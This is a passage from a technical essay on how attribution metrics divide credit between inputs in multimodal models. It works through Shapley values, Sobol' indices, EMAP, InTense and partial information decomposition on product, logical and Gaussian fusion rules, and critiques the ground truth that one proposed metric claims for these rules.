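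They also make the practical argument that integrated gradients takes less computation. Exact Shapley values for d inputs depend on d·2^(d−1) separate increments (*Model free variable importance for high dimensional data*, 2022), which is 4 for two modalities and more than ten million for twenty features. Integrated gradients needs between 20 and 300 evaluations of the network, according to Sundararajan and colleagues. This advantage disappears when the two modalities are the only inputs.

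### The variance of a product

For the whole distribution, write each input as its mean plus a deviation, X1 = μ1 + D1 and X2 = μ2 + D2. Multiplying out gives the strips and the corner again, this time with the means as the baseline:

Y = μ1·μ2 + μ2·D1 + μ1·D2 + D1·D2

If the inputs are independent, the last three terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add up:

Var(Y) = μ2²·σ1² + μ1²·σ2² + σ1²·σ2²

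The first part belongs to X1, the second to X2 and the third to their interaction. When both means are zero, as in the test by Amit and colleagues, the first two parts are zero and the interaction accounts for all of the variance. If X1 = 2, for example, then Y = 2·X2, and the expected value of Y is still zero. But Y is more spread out than usual, so the mutual information between X1 and Y is above zero even though X1's share of the variance is zero.

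The expected 50/50 split depends on a rule for dividing the interaction between the inputs. One such rule, used by the Shapley effect, gives each input half of it; another counts all of it for both inputs and then normalises. Without such a rule, dividing one input's share of variance by the sum of both gives 0/0, and even a good estimator returns noise. Suppose a developer estimates each share of variance by the squared correlation between that input and the output. Both estimates shrink toward zero at the same rate as the sample grows, so their ratio never converges. X1's share of the total would fall outside 25 to 75 percent in about two runs out of three, however large the sample.

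Weighting the inputs doesn't make the product a harder test, because multiplying X2 by 10 multiplies the whole output by 10 and leaves the variance shares unchanged. Shifting the means does change the shares. If X1 has a mean of 1 and X2 a mean of 3, both with a variance of 1, the three parts of the output variance are 9, 1 and 1. X1 then accounts for 81.8 percent of the variance, X2 for 9.1 percent and the interaction for 9.1 percent.

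The formula X1·X2 is as symmetric as before, but the inputs are no longer interchangeable. It may seem odd that the input with the smaller mean dominates. In a product, what counts is how much an input varies relative to its mean, and X1 typically varies by 100 percent of its mean while X2 varies by 33 percent. Depending on the target quantity, X1's share under this one rule and distribution can be anything from 50 to 90 percent:

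| Target quantity | X1 | X2 | X1's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance, interaction left out | 81.8% | 9.1% | 90% |
| Variance, interaction halved (Shapley effect) | 86.4% | 13.6% | 86% |
| Variance, interaction counted for both | 90.9% | 18.2% | 83% |
| Mean absolute Shapley value, baseline at the means | 2.39 | 0.80 | 75% |
| Mean absolute Shapley value, baseline at zero | 1.75 | 1.75 | 50% |

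A test with these means would distinguish five metrics that a test with zero means either treats as equal or leaves undefined.

### Sobol' indices and the Ishigami function

The first and third rows of the table correspond to the first-order and total Sobol' indices. The total index has a formula that covers all of an input's interactions at once:

Tᵢ = 1 − Var(E[Y | all inputs except Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

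The total index of Xᵢ is the fraction of the variance that remains, on average, when we know every input except Xᵢ. For the product with zero means, both first-order indices are 0 and both total indices are 1. When there are interactions, the first-order indices add up to less than 1, and the total indices add up to more than 1 because an interaction between two inputs is counted in the total index of each.

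The Ishigami function has both an interaction and a separate term:

Y = sin X1 + 7·sin² X2 + 0.1·X3⁴·sin X1

The three inputs are independent and uniform between −π and π. Collecting the terms with sin X1 gives

Y = (1 + 0.1·X3⁴)·sin X1 + 7·sin² X2

which is a product plus a function of X2, so the variance formula above applies. The factor sin X1 has a mean of 0 and a variance of ½. The factor 1 + 0.1·X3⁴ has a mean of 2.948 and a variance of 6.747. X1 alone therefore contributes 2.948²·½ = 4.346 to the variance, X3 alone contributes 0²·6.747 = 0, and their interaction contributes ½·6.747 = 3.374. The X2 term has a variance of 49/8 = 6.125. The total is 13.845.

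| | X1 | X2 | X3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order index | 31.4% | 44.2% | 0% | 75.6% |
| Total index | 55.8% | 44.2% | 24.4% | 124.4% |
| Shapley effect | 43.6% | 44.2% | 12.2% | 100% |

X3 has no effect on its own because sin X1 is positive as often as it is negative. A large X3 makes the output vary more but doesn't change its average. The first-order index therefore doesn't distinguish X3 from a null input, and an analyst who fixed X3 at a convenient value for that reason would lose or distort almost a quarter of the variance. The most important input also depends on the index used. X2 ranks first by the first-order index and X1 by the total index, while their Shapley effects are almost equal.

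### EMAP: removing the interaction

Some tools separate the interaction from the rest instead of dividing it. Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, wanted to know whether vision-language classifiers gain accuracy by combining picture and text, or whether they just add up a score for the picture and a score for the text. Their tool, empirical multimodally-additive projection (EMAP), replaces a model's predictions by those of the closest additive model. It works as follows for a set of N text-image pairs:

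1. Run the model on every text with every image, including mismatched pairs. This gives a table of N² outputs.
2. Average each row to get one number per text, and each column to get one number per image.
3. For each original pair, add the text's average and the image's average, and subtract the average of the whole table.

Hessel and Lee prove that EMAP is the additive function closest to the full table in squared error. They also work through a small example in which a model outputs −1.3, 3.0 and 0.7 for three matching pairs. For the first pair, the text's average is −0.4, the image's average is 0.2 and the overall average is 0.6, so EMAP returns −0.4 + 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.8. For the other two pairs, it returns 2.1 and 0.5.

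For the rule X1·X2 with independent inputs, the average over X2 is μ2·x1 and the average over X1 is μ1·x2, so EMAP returns

μ2·x1 + μ1·x2 − μ1·μ2

When both inputs have zero mean, the additive projection of their product is zero for every case. On a finite sample, the sample means replace μ1 and μ2, so a small additive part remains. With means of 1 and 3, the projection keeps the two terms that each depend on one input and loses only the interaction term, (x1 − μ1)(x2 − μ2), which accounts for 9.1 percent of the variance.

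Hessel and Lee also tested EMAP on a sum of 100 products, the dot product of two vectors. They drew pairs of random directions in 100 dimensions and labelled each pair by whether its dot product was positive or negative, leaving out pairs whose dot product was close to zero. They then converted the two vectors in each pair into an artificial "image" of 2,000 numbers and an artificial "text" of 1,000 numbers. A support vector machine with a polynomial kernel reached 99.6 percent accuracy, which fell to 49.4 percent under EMAP. A neural network's accuracy fell from 99.0 to 53.8 percent. Both EMAP accuracies are close to chance, as they should be, because neither vector alone predicts the sign.

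Results on real tasks were more mixed. On VQA 2.0, a set of questions about images balanced so that the question alone would not suffice, LXMERT's accuracy dropped from 70.3 to 40.5 percent. On six of seven tasks without such balancing, including sentiment and popularity prediction, the best model lost almost no performance, although it could represent interactions and often beat a linear model. Hessel and Lee conclude that interactions usually didn't cause the better performance. They measured accuracy on two of the six tasks, which depends only on the top-scoring label, and AUC on the other four, which depends only on how the scores rank the cases. An interaction that changes the scores without changing the label or the ranking would go unnoticed.

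### Separate scores for multiplicative terms

EMAP returns one comparison for the whole model. *Interpretable Tensor Fusion* (Varshneya, Ledent and colleagues, 2024) introduces InTense, a network that gives each modality and each combination of modalities its own relevance score. A subnetwork turns each modality into a list of numbers. For each combination, InTense multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other and treats the products as an extra modality. A final layer takes a weighted sum of everything, and the size of the weights for a modality or combination determines its relevance score.

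In early experiments the scores for combinations were far too high, even when the data contained no interaction. If each list contains a constant, as in (1, u) and (1, v), the products include 1·u and 1·v, so the "interaction" contains both original inputs. Training also favours representing a plain sum as an interaction, because it penalises the total size of the weights. If the right answer is 3u + 4v, the weights for two separate modalities have sizes 3 and 4, which total 7, but inside the combination they form a single list of size √(3² + 4²) = 5.

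Subtracting the mean from each list before multiplying solves this by turning constants into zeros. This is not enough with three modalities. If the second and third lists are always equal and each is +1 or −1 at random, both have a mean of zero, but their product is always 1, so the three-way product reproduces the first modality. Varshneya and colleagues therefore also subtract terms for the averages of products within every combination, and prove that a higher-order term can then no longer substitute for a lower-order one.

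They tested the scores on artificial gene sequences of 100 letters each. In the first dataset, ten modalities were independent, and three of them contained a short sequence that revealed the class, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. InTense scored these three in the right order and the other seven near zero. In the second dataset, the label depended on whether exactly one of the first two modalities contained a certain sequence, and the third modality was irrelevant. This is an XOR rule, which is a product up to sign if we code presence and absence as +1 and −1. InTense gave a high score only to the combination of the first two modalities. An earlier method, MultiRoute, gave its highest score to the combination of all three, and so did InTense with a simpler normalisation.

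These results are good on the most important point, whether a method invents interactions. They don't establish that the sizes of the scores are right, because the answer key contains no sizes. Varshneya and colleagues compare the first dataset's scores with intuition and with the accuracy of models trained on one modality at a time, and show the scores only in charts. They could have used a numerical key. If a modality has probability p, a perfect classifier that sees only that modality recognises the class in a fraction p of cases and guesses in the rest, so its accuracy is (1 + p)/2, or 60, 65 and 75 percent. The developers would still have had to define which relevance score should correspond to an accuracy of 65 percent.

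### Whether to divide an interaction at all

The argument for dividing a joint effect is completeness, which means that the scores add up to the change in the output. Each score can then be read as a part of that change, which Sundararajan and colleagues consider desirable when people use the output as a number, such as an insurance premium. The Shapley value and integrated gradients both correspond to cost-sharing methods in economics, which divide the full bill for something several parties have used together. Giving a single percentage for the text and another for the image also requires assigning the interaction to one of them or splitting it between them.

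Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, by contrast, use x1·x2 as an example of a "pure interaction", a function whose only effect is an interaction between its inputs. They argue that a method that reports interactions should give the pair a score and give each input alone zero. Dividing the score between the inputs loses the information about whether the effect came from the interaction or from each input alone. For example, with a baseline of zero, each input gets a score of 3 for the product x1·x2 at (2, 3). Each also gets 3 for the sum x1 + x2 at (3, 3), where it contributes 3 by itself.

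A real experiment shows this loss. *SHAPE* (Hu, Li and Zhou, 2022) computes Shapley values with a model's accuracy as the payoff and reports the interaction separately as a cooperation score. One of its datasets, SNLI, asks whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. For a model that joins both sentences at the start, the premise scores 21.34, the hypothesis 38.25 and the cooperation 42.52. With two inputs, each Shapley value is the input's own effect plus half the cooperation. Half of 42.52 is 21.26, so the premise's own effect is only 0.08. The shares alone, 36 percent for the premise and 64 percent for the hypothesis, would suggest that the premise is a moderately useful input. Reporting both kinds of score seems clearly better than reporting only the shares.

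However, methods that score pairs separately from single inputs can also divide the product differently. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn describe two such methods. At (2, 3) with a baseline of zero, the Shapley-Taylor index gives the pair a score of 6 and each single input 0. Integrated Hessians, which applies integrated gradients twice, gives the pair 3 and each single input 1.5. Both sets of scores add up to 6, but only the Shapley-Taylor index assigns the whole product to the interaction. With a baseline of (1, 1), it also gives the single inputs nonzero scores, 1 and 2, and gives the pair 2.

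Whether the inputs interact at all depends on the scale of the output. For positive inputs, ln(X1·X2) = ln X1 + ln X2, so the interaction disappears if we measure the logarithm of the output instead. Likewise, a classifier can have no interaction in its raw scores but a strong one in the probabilities it computes from them. Hessel and Lee apply EMAP to the raw scores.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn conclude that the choice of method must depend on the goal, and the rectangle shows why. Someone who could lose either factor needs to know that losing either one would remove all 6. Two partners who share a bill need 3 and 3, while an engineer checking whether a model combines its inputs needs the 6 as a joint effect. The five-rule test expects about 50/50 for the product. Removal to zero and the Shapley value both meet that expectation, so we cannot tell from this row which of these purposes a metric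 suits.

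## Logical rules and Gaussian sums: shared, unique and joint information

Amit and colleagues' metric uses only the unique parts, U1 and U2, in its score, so it does not divide joint effects. The ground truth for each of their fusion rules is therefore a pair of values, one for U1 and one for U2.

Ordinary information theory doesn't determine these values. Besides the equation for the sum of the four parts given earlier, it supplies only two more:

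I(X1; Y) = R + U1

I(X2; Y) = R + U2

For two inputs, fixing one of the four parts gives the other three by subtraction, so each version of PID only has to define one part. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, count at least 19 approaches since Williams and Beer introduced PID in 2010 and find no consensus on the best one.

### A definition based on bets

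Amit and colleagues use the definition of unique information that Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues (2013) proposed in *Quantifying unique information*. Suppose someone must choose an action whose payoff depends on Y, and may first look at either X1 or X2, but not both. X1 has unique information about Y if, for at least one set of actions and payoffs, looking at X1 gives a higher expected payoff than looking at X2. *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (2014) describes the same idea in terms of proof, where a person who has unique information must be able to prove that her variable contains something the other variable does not.

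The payoff from looking at X1 depends only on how X1 relates to Y, and the payoff from looking at X2 depends only on how X2 relates to Y. Bertschinger and colleagues conclude that unique information should depend on these two relations alone. Let p be the true joint distribution, and let Δp be the set of all joint distributions q that keep both relations, so that q(x1, y) = p(x1, y) and q(x2, y) = p(x2, y). The four parts are then

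U1 = min over q in Δp of I_q(X1; Y | X2)

U2 = min over q in Δp of I_q(X2; Y | X1)

R = I(X1; Y) − U1

S = I(X1, X2; Y) − min over q in Δp of I_q(X1, X2; Y)

The conditional mutual information I(X1; Y | X2) is what X1 adds about Y once X2 is known. Under the true distribution it equals U1 + S, the unique information in X1 plus what the two inputs reveal only together. To separate these, the definition varies how the two inputs occur together while keeping each input's own relationship to Y fixed. U1 is the smallest value of I(X1; Y | X2) that this allows.

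Bertschinger and colleagues prove that U1 is zero exactly when someone who has only X2 and a source of random noise can generate a variable that relates to Y just as X1 does. That person can then match the payoff of anyone who looks at X1, whatever the bet. An important special case for symmetric rules is when X1 and X2 have the same joint distribution with Y. Each is then already a substitute for the other, so both unique parts are zero.

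### XOR, AND and OR

The exact values are known for two independent fair bits. *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions* (Liang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) lists them next to the results of its two estimators, which recover all of them. The same estimators were much less accurate on data generated from known latent variables.

| Rule | Redundant | Unique to X1 | Unique to X2 | Synergistic |
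|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 bit |
| AND | 0.31 bits | 0 | 0 | 0.5 bits |
| OR | 0.31 bits | 0 | 0 | 0.5 bits |

XOR is 1 when exactly one input is 1. Given only X1, Y is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, so I(X1; Y) = 0 and R + U1 = 0. If neither part can be negative, both are zero. The same holds for X2, so the full bit of information about Y must be synergy. This argument doesn't depend on the definition of Bertschinger and colleagues, so every PID without negative parts gives the same answer.

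AND does require a definition. Y is 1 in one case out of four, so its entropy is 0.811 bits. If X1 is 0, Y is certainly 0. If X1 is 1, Y is a fair coin. On average half a bit of uncertainty remains, and I(X1; Y) = 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits. X2 relates to Y in the same way, so neither input has unique information. All 0.311 bits are redundant, which leaves 0.5 bits of synergy. The distribution q that attains the minimum can be written out in full:

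| X1 | X2 | Y | True probability | Probability under q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Under both distributions, X1 = 0 and Y = 0 occur together half the time, and X1 = 1 occurs equally often with Y = 0 and Y = 1. The same is true of X2. But under q the inputs are always equal, so X1 adds no information about Y to what X2 already provides. The same argument holds for OR with 0 and 1 swapped throughout.

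Amit and colleagues describe AND differently, expecting little redundancy and "some unique information" because a zero in either input forces the output to zero. Shekhar likewise calls AND a blend of unique and synergistic information. They are right that each input is informative on its own, but under the definition they adopted this information is redundant, because any bettor would do equally well with the other input. Amit and colleagues report that their estimates match the theoretical characteristics of each logical rule, but their estimates for AND cannot match both the verbal description and the exact values.

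Amit and colleagues ran five logical tests: AND, XOR, Y = X1, Y = X2, and a case with two identical inputs. The contribution share, U1/(U1 + U2), is defined only for Y = X1 and Y = X2. In the other three tests, it is 0/0. The tests can therefore check the four parts of the PID, but they provide little evidence about the score that the developers later report for real models.

### Do other methods miss XOR?

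Shekhar calls XOR the stress test for attribution metrics and claims that perturbation, gradient and Shapley methods all return values near zero for both inputs. This claim is easy to check by hand, at least for a system that computes XOR perfectly, which a network trained on XOR may not do.

A perturbation test shuffles X1 across the cases, so that each case gets its X1 from another case. Accuracy then falls from 100 to 50 percent, which is no better than a coin toss. Shuffling X2 has the same effect, so both inputs look as important as an input can look in this test.

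For the Shapley value, take a case with X1 = 1 and X2 = 0, where the correct output is 1, and average over both values of any absent input. With no inputs present the expected output is ½. With either input alone it is still ½, and with both it is 1. Each input therefore gets

φ = ½·(½ − ½) + ½·(1 − ½) = 0.25

The two scores add up to 0.5, the distance between the output and its average. When the output is 0, each score is −0.25.

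Computing gradients requires a smooth version of XOR, such as X1 + X2 − 2·X1·X2, which matches XOR whenever both inputs are 0 or 1. Its gradient with respect to X1 is 1 − 2·X2, which is +1 or −1 at those inputs.

The signed Shapley values and the signed gradients both average to zero over all cases, because positive and negative values cancel as they do in a weighted sum of signed scores. Shapley values can also be zero for a single case, depending on the baseline. With a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), each input raises the output by 1 if it is added first and lowers it by 1 if it is added second, so both Shapley values are zero. These zeros depend on choices about averaging and baselines. Only measures that examine each input on its own, such as I(X1; Y) and the first-order share of variance, must return zero. Shekhar's explanation, that each modality looks unimportant when "examined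 alone", fits those measures but not the Shapley value, which also counts what an input adds when the other is present.

A better argument for PID here is that a synergy of 1 bit shows that the inputs work only in combination, which two scores of 0.25 don't show. However, the contribution share discards the synergy and is undefined on XOR, where a Shapley split at least gives the correct 50/50.

### The weaker input of a Gaussian sum

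For the weighted sums in the five-rule test, the unique information follows from a theorem about Gaussian variables. In *Exploration of synergistic and redundant information sharing*, Barrett (2014) proved that if both inputs and the output are jointly Gaussian, and the output is a single number, the input with less information about the output has no unique information. The theorem covers every PID without negative parts whose unique and redundant information depend only on how each input relates to the output, including the one Amit and colleagues use.

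Barrett's proof uses covariance matrices. Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo (2026), in *Between Hi-Fi and MMI*, have a shorter one for single-number inputs, which builds the weaker input as a noisy copy of the stronger. For Y = aX1 + bX2 with independent standard normal inputs and 0 < a ≤ b, the copy is

X1* = (a/b)·X2 + √(1 − a²/b²)·Z

where Z is fresh standard normal noise. (A negative weight makes no difference, since we can flip the sign of that input.)

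1. The variance of X1* is a²/b² + (1 − a²/b²) = 1, the same as that of X1.
2. The covariance of X2 with Y is b, so the covariance of X1* with Y is (a/b)·b = a. This is also the covariance of X1 with Y.
3. Means, variances and the covariance determine the joint distribution of two Gaussian variables completely. So X1* relates to Y exactly as X1 does.
4. Once we know X2, the only thing left to learn from X1* is Z, which has nothing to do with Y. So X1* adds nothing to X2, the minimum in the definition is zero, and U1 = 0.

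With weights 1 and 10, the copy is 0.1·X2 + 0.995·Z. The copy is mostly noise, but it predicts Y exactly as well as X1 alone, which has a correlation of only 0.1 with Y. In *Partial Information Decomposition via Deficiency for Multivariate Gaussians*, Venkatesh and Schamberg (2021) explain that Barrett's theorem holds because this kind of substitution is possible, a property known as Blackwell sufficiency.

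Since U1 = 0, the redundancy is all of I(X1; Y). Using the formulas for mutual information derived earlier, the stronger input has

U2 = I(X2; Y) − I(X1; Y) = ½·ln(1 + b²/a²) − ½·ln(1 + a²/b²) = ln(b/a)

The synergy is infinite because the two inputs together determine a continuous output exactly. Barrett found that synergy also grows without limit as the noise in a Gaussian system disappears. This is why X1 can be indispensable under X1 + 10·X2 despite having no unique information. X2 is always the better input to have alone, but determining Y exactly also requires X1, and the benefit of adding X1 counts as synergy under this definition.

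### What the five rules should have returned

| Fusion rule | U1 | U2 | Share of X1 by definition | Share of X1 that Shekhar expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y = X1 + X2 | 0 | 0 | 0/0, undefined | about 50% |
| Y = X1·X2 | 0 | 0 | 0/0, undefined | about 50% |
| Y = X1 + 10·X2 | 0 | ln 10 = 2.30 nats | 0% | "Low" |
| Y = X1 + 100·X2 | 0 | ln 100 = 4.61 nats | 0% | "Very low" |
| Y = X2 | 0 | infinite | 0% | about 0% |

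The values of U1 and U2 follow from the definition and Barrett's theorem, but neither Barrett nor Amit and colleagues report them for these rules. The theorem does not cover the product, because a product of two normal variables is not normal. But X1 and X2 each have the same joint distribution with their product, so either can replace the other and neither has unique information. For Y = X2, X1 carries no information about the output, so it has no unique information.

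By this definition X1 gets 0 percent whether its weight is a tenth or a hundredth of the other weight, and also when the rule doesn't use it. It gets 0 percent even under X1 + 1.01·X2, where U2 is only 0.01 nats, because that is all the unique information there is. As the weight of X2 rises past 1, the share of X1 jumps from 100 to 0 percent, and it is undefined at exactly 1. Shekhar counts it in the metric's favour that at weights 1 and 10 it "does not snap to 100/0" and that the shift is gradual as the weight grows, but under the chosen definition it should snap. The symmetry argument for the sum and the product correctly shows that U1 equals U2, but equal values give a 50/50 split only if they are not zero.

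The metric operates on binned data, however, and Van Santen and colleagues note that the Gaussian results don't carry over exactly to discretised data. After binning, the copy of X1 may no longer be perfect, so X1 can have a little unique information. For weights 1 and 10, this is at most 0.0050 nats, the information X1 had before binning, because binning cannot increase mutual information. X2 still has 0.55 nats when every variable has only two bins, split at zero, and more with finer bins. The share of X1 therefore cannot exceed 0.9 percent. If its bar is clearly above zero, as in the preprint's chart, most of the height must come from the finite sample or the solver.

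For the sum and the product, if both inputs had identical bins, the score would be exactly 0/0. The reported 50 percent must then be a ratio of two errors, which are about equal because the procedure treats the inputs alike. Shekhar mentions a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ in the score to avoid division by nearly zero, but doesn't say where in the formula it goes. Adding it to each unique part would turn 0/0 into exactly 50/50, while adding it only to the denominator would give both inputs a score of zero.

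The expected shares still don't hold when the inputs are vectors, as Shekhar describes them. If the rule combines the vectors component by component and the components are independent, each input's total unique information is the sum of its unique information in each component. Bertschinger and colleagues prove this additivity for variables with finitely many values, and the copying argument works for each Gaussian component. With 50 components and weights 1 and 10, U1 is zero and U2 is about 115 nats (50 times 2.30).

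Both inputs can have unique information about a vector output if they determine different components of it. Venkatesh and Schamberg use such a case to show that Barrett's theorem fails for vectors. Their output has two independent components, with X1 a noisy version of one and X2 a noisy version of the other. A simpler rule gives an intermediate share. Let X1 be one fair bit and X2 three more, all independent, and let Y list all four. Then U1 is 1 bit, U2 is 3 bits, and the correct share of X1 is 25 percent. None of the five rules tested has a correct share strictly between 0 and 100 percent, so the test cannot show whether the metric would recover one.

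The problem also extends beyond sums. Liang and colleagues studied a classification task in which the label Y is +1 or −1 at random, and X1 and X2 are normal with variance 1 and means m1·Y and m2·Y. If m1 is closer to zero than m2, we can multiply X2 by m1/m2 and add noise to obtain a variable with the same distribution as X1 for each value of Y, so X1 again has no unique information. Consistent with this, Liang and colleagues found that redundancy and synergy peak when the two means are equal, and that unique information dominates when one mean is close to zero. They then described the same points by a signed distance from the origin and an angle, instead of by X1 and X2. The total information stayed the same, but the redundancy disappeared and the angle had no unique information. PID values therefore depend on how the data are divided into inputs, and a developer who changes that division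 has to derive the ground truth again.

### A Shapley split of the same information

One alternative is to keep mutual information as the quantity and use the Shapley value to divide it. The payoff of a set of inputs is then the information that the set carries about Y. This needs a finite total, so let Y = X1 + 10·X2 + N, where N is independent noise with variance 1. The variance of Y is 102. It falls to 101 if we know X1, to 2 if we know X2 and to 1 if we know both, which gives

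I(X1; Y) = ½·ln(102/101) = 0.005 nats

I(X2; Y) = ½·ln(102/2) = 1.966 nats

I(X1, X2; Y) = ½·ln 102 = 2.312 nats

X1 adds 0.005 nats when it is added first and 2.312 − 1.966 = 0.347 nats when it is added second. The average is 0.176 nats, or 7.6 percent of the total, and X2 gets the other 92.4 percent. Amit and colleagues' contribution share is still 0/100, because Barrett's theorem still applies when Gaussian noise is added.

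The relation between the two scores is simple. Arriving first, X1 adds U1 + R, and arriving second it adds U1 + S, so

φ1 = U1 + ½·(R + S)

The Shapley value gives each input its unique information plus half of the shared information and half of the synergy. In this example the synergy is 0.347 nats, and half of it accounts for nearly all of X1's score.

The 7.6 percent depends on the noise, though. If the standard deviation of N falls from 1 to 0.01, X1's share rises to 33 percent, and it approaches 50 percent as the noise vanishes. With very little noise, whichever input is added last contributes a very large amount of information, so the weights hardly matter. A developer who used this split as the correct answer for the noise-free rule X1 + 10·X2 would have to add noise or bin the values to keep the information finite, and the answer would depend on that choice.

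### Other definitions of unique information

For two inputs, Van Santen and colleagues make it easy to see how much of this depends on the definition of Bertschinger and colleagues. If none of the four parts may be negative, redundancy is at most the smaller of I(X1; Y) and I(X2; Y), and at least the larger of zero and I(X1; Y) + I(X2; Y) − I(X1, X2; Y). Within this range, increasing redundancy lowers each unique part and raises synergy by the same amount.

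The table below compares four definitions. Van Santen and colleagues calculated the decompositions of AND, and the shares for the noise-free Gaussian rules follow from their formulas.

| Definition | AND: redundant / unique to each / synergistic, in bits | X1's share, X1 + X2 | X1's share, X1 + 10·X2 | X1's share, X1·X2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum mutual information | 0.31 / 0 / 0.50 | 0/0 | 0% | 0/0 |
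| Bertschinger and colleagues | 0.31 / 0 / 0.50 | 0/0 | 0% | 0/0 |
| Dependency constraints (I_dep) | 0.08 / 0.23 / 0.27 | 50% | 0.002% | 50% |
| Hi-Fi | 0 / 0.31 / 0.19 | 50% | 0.22% | 50% |

Minimum mutual information sets the redundancy to the smaller of the two single-input values. It is appealing because, for Gaussian variables, it has a closed formula and agrees with several better-motivated definitions when the output is a single number. The standard objection, which Liardi and colleagues repeat, is that it compares amounts of information without regard to content. Suppose X1 and X2 are independent bits and Y lists both. Each input reveals a different bit, but because the amounts are equal, one bit is redundant and none is unique under this definition. The definition of Bertschinger and colleagues correctly gives one unique bit to each input.

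The argument for the definition of Bertschinger and colleagues is that it has a practical meaning. If an input has zero unique information, nobody who has the other input could do better on any bet by switching to it. The definition also never infers synergy from each input's separate relation to the output alone, which they consider natural because synergy should concern the combination. Liardi and colleagues report two main criticisms. Critics have shown that the search over distributions can introduce correlations between the inputs that don't exist. In the table for AND, for example, q makes two independent bits identical. Others find the betting set-up too restrictive, because payoffs in a broader class of games can depend on more than each input's separate relation to the output. The definition is also limited to two inputs, which is enough for text and image but not for text, image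 and sound.

I_dep compares the true distribution with reference distributions that keep some of its dependencies and are otherwise as random as possible. For AND with independent inputs, it gives some redundancy, but much less than the maximum.

Hi-Fi began as a method for measuring feature importance. In the two-input form that Van Santen and colleagues analyse, it sets redundancy as low as possible, so neither redundancy nor synergy exceeds what the net balance requires. When the inputs are independent, its redundancy is always zero, as many people would expect, and the unique parts are I(X1; Y) and I(X2; Y).

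This definition would match all five of Shekhar's expectations in the five-rule test. For the sums, its shares are the mutual-information shares calculated earlier, and X1 gets 50 percent for the product and zero for Y = X2. It would also justify Amit and colleagues' expectation that AND contains unique information. So these expectations are coherent, but they fit a different definition from the one the metric uses.

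Switching the metric to Hi-Fi would have a drawback on real data, where a picture and its caption overlap. Suppose both inputs contain the same bit W, each also has a private bit, and Y consists of W and the XOR of the private bits. Y then has one redundant bit and one synergistic bit, but these cancel in the net balance, so Hi-Fi reports neither and instead gives each input one unique bit. The other three definitions in the table get this case right.

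Some definitions, which work on individual outcomes, also allow negative parts. Liardi and colleagues explain that proponents of these definitions interpret a negative part as misinformation, because the input made the true outcome look less likely. The values tabulated by Van Santen and colleagues imply that Finn and Lizier's measure gives each input of AND −0.25 bits of unique information. Dividing each input's value by the sum of the two would give −0.25/−0.5, or 50 percent, so the percentage would not show that the values were negative.

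The Shapley split of mutual information does not depend on which definition is chosen. If one definition gives a smaller U1 than another, its R and S are each larger by the same amount. X1 is credited with U1 plus half of R and half of S, so φ1 is the same under every definition, including those that allow negative parts. For AND, each input receives ½·(0.311 + 0.5) = 0.41 bits.

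## Correlated inputs and inputs that only cancel noise

The shares derived so far for the five rules assume that X1 and X2 are independent. A photograph and its caption are correlated because someone wrote the caption to fit the photograph. With correlated inputs, two people can use the Shapley value with the same fusion rule and input distribution and still derive different shares, because they replace an absent input with different values.

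### One rule with two answers

Suppose the rule is Y = X1, and X1 and X2 are standard normal with a correlation of 0.9. Independent replacement gives an absent input a random value from its own distribution, regardless of the remaining inputs' values. Replacing X2 this way never changes the output, so X2 gets 0 percent.

Under conditional replacement, the absent input gets a value that fits the inputs that remain. If X2 is 2, for example, X1 is 1.8 on average. X2 alone therefore explains 0.9² = 81 percent of the variance of Y, and the Shapley split of the variance is

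φ1 = ½·1 + ½·(1 − 0.81) = 0.595

φ2 = ½·0.81 + ½·(1 − 1) = 0.405

Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, give the general result that the unused input gets a share of ρ²/2 when the correlation is ρ. This share approaches 50 percent as ρ approaches 1.

The first-order Sobol' indices are 100 percent for X1 and 81 percent for X2, while the total indices are 19 and 0 percent. With independent inputs, an input's total index is never smaller than its first-order index. Here it is much smaller because knowing X2 already removes most of the uncertainty that knowing X1 would remove.

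### The case for independent replacement

The obvious objection to the 40.5 percent is that the function does not use X2. Sundararajan and Najmi make this objection in *The many Shapley values for model explanation* with the function y², which does not use the other input, x. The pair (x, y) is almost always (1, 1) or (1, 2), with equal probability, and very rarely (5, 5). At (5, 5) the output is 25, against an average of about 2.5. Conditional replacement credits x with half of the difference, 11.25, because x = 5 implies y = 5. In a fairness audit, such a score could suggest that a model relies on an attribute it does not use. In a linear model of diabetes progression fitted to data on 442 patients, seven of the ten inputs also had nonzero conditional Shapley values even though their coefficients were zero.

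Conditional replacement is also hard to estimate. Suppose an estimator fills in absent inputs from cases that match on the present inputs. If every value occurs only once, the only match is the case being explained. The first input added then gets the whole difference from the average, so all inputs end up with equal scores. In the five-rule test, where the inputs are continuous, this estimator would return 50/50 for every rule, including Y = X2, and would pass the test for the sum and the product. Sundararajan and Najmi tried counting near matches as matches, which helps, but the scores then depend on how close a match has to be.

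They also make a weaker complaint, that the conditional scores for a sum of two functions are not the sums of the scores for each function. The scores do add up if both inputs are present throughout, but their example scores each function with only the input it uses and the sum with both.

Independent replacement is also ambiguous when several inputs are absent at once, because they can be drawn together or separately. Suppose x1 and x2 are always equal, with 0 and 1 equally likely, and the rule is x1·x2. If we draw the absent pair together, the average output is 0.5, and the scores at (1, 1) add up to 0.5. If we draw each input separately, the average output is 0.25, and the scores add up to 0.75.

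### The case for conditional replacement

Independent replacement can create combinations of inputs that never occur. In one of Owen and Prieur's examples, (x1, x2) can only be (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 0). The rules x1 + x2 and max(x1, x2) give the same output in all three cases, but at (1, 1) they give 2 and 1. If the three cases are equally likely, independent replacement gives x1 a Shapley value of 2/3 at (1, 0) under the sum and 1/2 under the maximum, while conditional replacement gives 5/12 under both. With a trained network, the output at an impossible combination depends on how the network extrapolates.

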